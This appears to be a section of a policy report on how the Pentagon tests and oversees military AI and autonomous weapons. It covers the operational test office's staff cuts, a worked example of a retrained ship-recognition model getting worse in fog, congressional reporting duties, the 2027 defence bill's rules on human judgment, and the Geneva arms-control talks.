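The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is more independent. Congress created the post in 1983 because lawmakers doubted that the services were testing their own weapons strictly enough. The Senate confirms the director, who reports to the defence secretary and sends Congress a yearly account of how weapons performed. The services' test units run most trials, but the director approves the test plans for important programmes and judges whether the tests were realistic and whether the weapon works for ordinary troops.

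The director also has some power over the timing of major weapons programmes. By law, the Pentagon generally cannot move such a programme beyond limited early production until it has completed its operational tests and the director has reported on them. This works well for a missile, because full production has to wait, but less well for software, which a company can copy to thousands of users in a day. Many AI tools are also not major weapons programmes. The director can choose to oversee smaller programmes, but needs staff to do it.

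In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46. He said an internal review had found redundant work there that slowed weapons delivery, and he expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. Five months earlier, the office had issued a manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and it now has about half as many people to see that programmes follow it.

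The remaining staff will probably have to put the large programmes first, because the law requires them to report on those. A targeting tool that a command has licensed from a software company would then be more likely to go without an outside test.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because testing teaches troops where a system works and where it doesn't. The Pentagon similarly argued in its 2022 plan that trust speeds adoption. A soldier may switch off a drone detector, for example, after seeing it mistake birds for drones all week.

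### Why a retrained model needs new tests

Retraining can make a model worse at old tasks because it changes many of the internal numbers that the model also uses to recognise everything else. This decline may not show up in the model's average score.

Suppose the Navy tests ship-recognition software on 900 images taken in clear weather and 100 taken in fog. Engineers then retrain it on thousands of new images, nearly all taken in clear weather.

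| Version | Correct in clear weather | Correct in fog | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 855 of 900 (95%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 935 of 1,000 (93.5%) |
| Retrained | 873 of 900 (97%) | 65 of 100 (65%) | 938 of 1,000 (93.8%) |

The new version has a slightly better overall score, but its errors in fog have risen from 20 to 35. An official who saw only the last column would approve it, and a crew in the North Atlantic would be worse off. Testers therefore need to repeat the old tests, try the new examples, and report results separately for each kind of scene.

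A model can also become less accurate even if nobody changes it. If an enemy repaints its vehicles or hides launchers inside shipping containers, the model will have to classify objects unlike those it was tested on. GAO warned in 2022 that the Pentagon must monitor AI continuously after deployment to check that new data are not harming its performance, according to HS Today's *‘Critical Oversight, Resources, and Provisions’ Needed for DoD Acquisitions*.

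Such monitoring need not take much staff time. Suppose an imagery tool labels 10,000 objects a month and mislabelled about 5 per cent of objects in testing. Analysts could check 200 randomly chosen labels each month, which would take about 17 hours at five minutes a label, and investigate if they found 16 or more errors. If the error rate had doubled to 10 per cent, they would have about an 86 per cent chance of noticing within a month. If the rate were still 5 per cent, they would raise a false alarm in about one month in 23.

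Monitoring catches errors only if analysts can find out what the detected object was. They can often check a satellite image against a later one. But a crew that shoots at a suspected drone from a moving vehicle may never recover the wreckage, so monitoring in combat would miss many errors. Testing before use is therefore more important for weapons than for office software.

### The cost of testing twice

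The Pentagon has a good case against duplicated tests. If the Army, Navy and Air Force each spent three months testing the same working drone detector, one after another, the last service would wait nine months for it, and troops could die in the meantime because they lacked it. Hegseth has argued that moving too slowly in military AI is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", and his counter-drone memo accordingly tells officials to reuse existing test results.

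That argument applies when two organisations test the same version for the same use. It does not apply to a retrained model, because the earlier tests were of different software. It also does not fully apply when the Navy has tested a model at sea and the Army then uses it in a city.

Once testers have a good collection of labelled images, a computer can do much of the repeated testing overnight by running each new version of a model on them. People then need to return to the test range only for what recorded images cannot show. The services could also share these collections. Six of the ten organisations told GAO that sharing responsible-AI resources and best practices would help them apply the tenets. To reuse another service's results safely, though, a service would need to know which version of the model the other had tested and under what conditions.

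## What Congress requires and what the 2027 defence bill would add

The Pentagon must obey statutes, though it can accept an auditor's advice without acting on it. Congress usually sets such requirements through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy and authorises spending. So far, Congress has mainly required the Pentagon to report on autonomous weapons. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved rules on how the military may use them, but the rules had not become law by early December.

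### The reports Congress already receives

The Congressional Research Service lists three duties from earlier defence laws.

| Law | What the Pentagon must send | Who receives it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, section 251 | Any change to Directive 3000.09, with the reasons, within 30 days | Defence committees | New readings of the old text |
| Fiscal 2025, section 1066 | A yearly report, through 2029, on lethal autonomous weapons approved and deployed | Defence committees | Semi-autonomous weapons and decision-support software |
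| Fiscal 2026, section 1061 | Notice of any waiver under the directive | Congress | Decisions that a weapon needs no senior review |

The Congressional Research Service mentions no duty to publish any of these documents. Committee members may read classified reports but cannot repeat the contents to voters.

A service that wants to field a drone without the three senior signatures the directive requires can ask for a waiver, which must be reported to Congress. It can also classify the drone as semi-autonomous, which none of the three laws clearly requires anyone to report. A service therefore faces more scrutiny if it openly asks for an exception than if it uses the semi-autonomous label. A yearly list of the weapons each service has exempted, with a sentence explaining each exemption, would remove most of the advantage of using the label.

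A committee could also learn that the Pentagon has deployed a weapon but not how often it attacks the wrong object, because the reporting duties cover approvals and policy rather than performance.

### The Senate committee's rules

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2027 defence bill by 18 votes to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that most of the bill's language on autonomous weapons comes from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Chris Coons of Delaware. The Republican majority accepted that language into the committee's draft, along with substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The same article reports that the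 committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) reproduces two headings from the bill that bear directly on these rules: section 1647, on policy for acquiring autonomous weapons and AI, and section 1653, on human oversight of the use of force.

The central rule is that personnel must "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, but the Senate text applies it more widely. According to NOTUS, the military could not use AI to plan attacks without incorporating such judgment. The bill also describes what a system must offer the people in charge of it:

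- supervision by human operators;
- a way to intervene or end an attack;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the controllers;
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets;
- compliance with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The bill would bar the military from using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", a ban that members of both parties had sought in 2023, and from using it to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. Both bans are narrower than some senators wanted. Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had proposed to ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons as well, and the Arms Control Association found the committee's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic bills.

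The bill would write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to ensure that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Hegseth has already halved the director's staff, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Unless appropriators refuse that cut, the office would lack the means to carry out its new duty, and the testing rules would have little effect.

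The Pentagon would also have to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress and keep a central repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The near misses may be the most useful, because a crew that stops a weapon just in time can explain what the software got wrong. If the weapon instead hits the wrong truck, the mistake may never be discovered.

Section 917 concerns a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, which would train forces, write doctrine and use the systems in operations. Accounts differ on whether the Pentagon would have to create it. The Arms Control Association calls the section a mandate, while the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary describes it as "permitting" the command. The difference matters less because Hegseth is already building a similar command through Project Agincourt.

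The committee also wants to speed up the use of AI through a department-wide system for deploying AI agents "at scale and speed", and it wants security standards for those agents. Section 1650, on "derived sourcing requirements" for AI outputs, could make a language model's summary easier to check if it requires the software to cite the reports behind each claim. Section 1046 calls for a report on the Pentagon's progress with its civilian harm policy.

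Section 1073 repeals existing reporting requirements. Its heading does not identify them, so anyone reading the final law will need to check whether the three duties in the table still apply.

### How the House bill differs

The House bill takes a lighter approach. It passed on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026), though MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives a different vote count. The MeriTalk article describes a programme to report, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. The programme would cover problems from development and purchase through to operation, presumably including those in software that only advises people or does office work.

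The committee version of the House bill also contained a "rapid deployment framework" to speed up the security approval and use of AI models on Pentagon platforms, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Neither MeriTalk account's list of the bill's technology provisions includes the House proposal to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning and target selection.

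More broadly, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found the House friendlier to industry and innovation, and the Senate more inclined to require reports and to restrict officials' travel until they meet set objectives.

### Testing the Senate text on real cases

Cases like those in earlier sections show how much the Senate's wording would leave to interpretation.

| Case | Relevant Senate rule | What it leaves open |
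|---|---|---|
| Maven proposes 1,000 targets, and officers spend about a minute on each | Human judgment in planning attacks | Whether a minute is "appropriate" |
| A drone finishes its attack after jamming cuts the link | Means to intervene and take manual control | Whether they must work without a link |
| Software warns a president of incoming missiles | No AI decision to launch | How far the president may rely on the warning |
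| An analyst traces phones from a protest | No AI tracking of protected groups | Searches that use ordinary databases |
| Planners strike a school still listed as a naval base | Incident repository | Whether an outdated record counts as a system failure |

In the Maven case, a Pentagon lawyer could argue that people exercised judgment when they set the software's confidence threshold, ranked target types and approved each strike. A critic could reply that nobody can check a building's history in a minute. The Senate text would not settle the argument, because NOTUS found that it does not specify what human judgment would look like.

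American courts can enforce a vague standard such as "reasonable care" because thousands of decisions have given it a fairly settled meaning. But judges rarely hear cases about military targeting, so the Pentagon's own lawyers would mostly decide what "appropriate" means. Congress could improve on this, without choosing a number itself, by requiring the Pentagon to write down, before it uses each system, how long a reviewer should have, what evidence the reviewer must see and what error rate is acceptable. An inspector could then compare practice with that document.

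The list of features is easier to enforce than the general standard, because an engineer can check whether a drone has a stop command. But a strict reading would prohibit some weapons the Pentagon already has. An operator can't take manual control of a drone once the enemy has jammed its radio, and the main purpose of terminal guidance is to let the drone continue without a link. Since the committee wants more autonomous weapons, it probably means that operators must be able to intervene while the link works. The final text should make that explicit, or the first serious dispute will be over whether the law allows a common type of drone.

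Keeping records is similarly difficult. A one-way drone destroys its memory when it hits its target, so the data survive only if the drone has already transmitted them, which a jammer may prevent. Engineers also cannot read a learned model's "logic" from the numbers inside it. A practical log would contain the image, the label, the confidence score, the software version and the time each person spent on the target. Such records could have settled most of the open questions about AI's part in the Minab strike.

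Whether the Pentagon would have to keep such records for Maven depends on which systems the final text covers. The committee's summary refers to a review process for "autonomous weapon systems and AI capabilities", which is broader than the directive and could include decision-support software. The rule on planning attacks also suggests that such software could be covered. But if the definition of a covered system is limited to weapons, Maven would be subject only to the vague standard of judgment, not the detailed duties.

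### Who could act on a breach

Congress could punish a breach by withholding money. The Senate bill already contains two sections that limit travel funds for the under secretary for research and engineering, the post held by Emil Michael. Such limits are only an irritant, but they take effect without a lawsuit. Committees can also call witnesses, and individual senators can block nominations, as Ron Wyden did to get information about data purchases released.

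The inspector general could investigate, though the Pentagon rejected the office's main recommendation on the civilian-harm programme, which is a discouraging precedent.

Courts would probably play a small part. Anthropic could sue over its designation as a supply chain risk because it lost business as a result. A family in Minab would find it much harder to sue, because American courts seldom hear claims by foreigners over military strikes and no published account of the Senate provisions describes a right for victims to sue.

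Putting the senior review into law might have its greatest effect inside the Pentagon. Hegseth can change Directive 3000.09 on his own authority. If the review were required by law, a lawyer or programme manager who insisted on it could cite the statute, and no defence secretary could overrule them by memo. Much would depend on whether the statute also copied the directive's open-ended waiver for "urgent military need".

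*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) also credits members of Congress with taking steps to regulate military AI, but finds that important gaps remain in protecting civilians.

### Whether a statute would age too fast

The best practical objection to the bill is Senator Mike Rounds's warning that an AI policy can be outdated within six months. He told NOTUS that lawmakers must also consider what adversaries are bringing to the battlefield. A law is harder to change than a directive. If Congress had written testing methods for image-recognition software into law in 2020, the Pentagon might now be applying them to language models, for which they make little sense, until Congress amended the law.

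Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by enshrining "the centrality of the human" in decisions to use force. Such a rule need not name a technology. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention, and that wording has barely changed since 2012, despite the arrival of deep learning and language models. A stand-alone Senate bill published by GovInfo repeats the definition.

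Rounds and Horowitz are mostly right about different parts of the bill. The rules on who decides, who keeps records and who reports failures should last. Test methods and error thresholds will change, so Congress would do better to require the Pentagon to set and publish them than to write them itself. Congress also revises defence policy every year, which would normally let it correct a mistake, but the struggle over the 2027 bill shows that it cannot count on this.

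### The bill in December 2026

The Senate had not debated its bill by mid-November. On 14 July a motion to begin debate failed by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, objected to the war with Iran and to the bill's total of about $1.15 trillion, according to MeriTalk. Democrats had largely written the bill's rules on autonomous weapons, but their opposition to the bill on other grounds delayed those rules.

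Staff from the two armed services committees began working on a compromise in September without waiting for a Senate vote. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that the committees' four leaders planned to meet the following week and that neither chamber was likely to vote before December. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, was unsure whether Trump would sign a compromise. Trump vetoed the fiscal year 2021 defence bill, and Congress overrode the veto.

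In early December the talks were nearly over, and leaders were considering joining the defence bill to a funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, had predicted that the two would "get resolved at the same time", Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported. Joining them would help the defence bill pass, because Congress badly needs the funding legislation, but it would also draw the bill into a dispute over Iran. Government funding runs out after 11 December, and Democrats want any extension to restrict offensive operations against Iran, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026).

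The negotiators had released no compromise text by then, so it is unclear which AI provisions will survive. Incident reporting has the best chance, because both chambers proposed a version of it. The rules on human judgment have Republican support in the Senate committee, and neither Legal 500 nor Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists them among the main disputes. Negotiators may agree on them, or the law firms' clients may just care more about other sections. *Defense Readout* does list the robotic command as unresolved.

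If Congress passes no final bill by 3 January 2027, both versions will expire and the legislative process will have to start again. The three existing reporting duties will continue.

The temporary funding law may restrain the Pentagon's drone plans more than any rule on AI does, because it generally bars the Pentagon from starting new programmes or raising production above fiscal year 2026 rates. The Pentagon also wanted $350 billion in extra defence money through reconciliation, including $53.6 billion for drones, but the House has adopted a budget plan that would let its armed services committee propose only $60 billion. Senate Republicans have since released a spending bill that moves nearly $69 billion of the extra requests into the ordinary budget. If that includes drone money, appropriators would regain a say over how the Pentagon spends it.

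### Oversight after the election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. By 12 November they had at least 255 seats in the House and, with allied independents, at least 55 in the Senate, according to Greenberg Traurig. They take control of the committees on 3 January 2027. Smith is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee. Reed, who co-wrote much of the Senate text on autonomous weapons, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee.

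Reed therefore has less to lose than most if the present bill fails, because he could put the same rules, or stricter ones, into the next one. But a new bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, and the Pentagon would keep buying under the old rules for months. Accepting a weaker text in December could be the better choice if it preserved the record-keeping and the senior review.

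The election will change oversight sooner than it changes the law. Smith said the day after the vote that oversight would be his party's top priority on the committee. He promised to hear more public testimony from senior officials, revive the investigations subcommittee and examine contracts with private companies. From January the committees can summon officials to explain the unpublished Minab report and the overdue revision of Directive 3000.09. They could also demand the classification decisions that existing law lets the services withhold. Democrats have promised intense scrutiny of contracts from Trump's first two years, which could leave too little time for the more tedious work of asking how often a drone's software is wrong.

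### The talks in Geneva

American law matters more because no binding treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A formal group of government experts took over the discussions in 2017. It has considered political declarations and regulation, but it works by consensus, so a single government can block a result. The countries have not agreed on how to define a lethal autonomous weapon.

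About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban on autonomous weapons before they spread, according to the Congressional Research Service. They doubt that machines can reliably tell civilians from fighters or weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and they ask who would be responsible for a mistake. The United States does not support a ban. In a March 2018 paper, it argued that automated target identification could make strikes more accurate and reduce the danger to civilians. Officials have also said the country may have to develop these weapons if its competitors do.

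The United States argues that autonomous weapons could be more accurate than soldiers. A drone that recognises a rocket launcher better than a frightened soldier does could save lives, and a ban would give up that benefit. Tests could support or refute this argument, but the Pentagon has published no error rates for its current systems, so other governments have to take it on trust.

The United States has preferred voluntary commitments. In November 2023 the State Department issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which creates no legal obligations. A year later, 58 states had endorsed it. At the expert group's session in March 2026, American diplomats again declined to accept fixed thresholds for human control.

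The Senate bill's requirements for supervision, a means of ending an attack and records of target selection resemble the fixed conditions that American diplomats have resisted abroad. If Congress enacted them, the United States could accept similar terms in a treaty with few additional limits on its own forces, and would gain a way to hold its rivals to those terms. If the final law kept only "appropriate levels of human judgment", American diplomats could continue to use that flexible phrase in the Geneva talks, with the backing of Congress.
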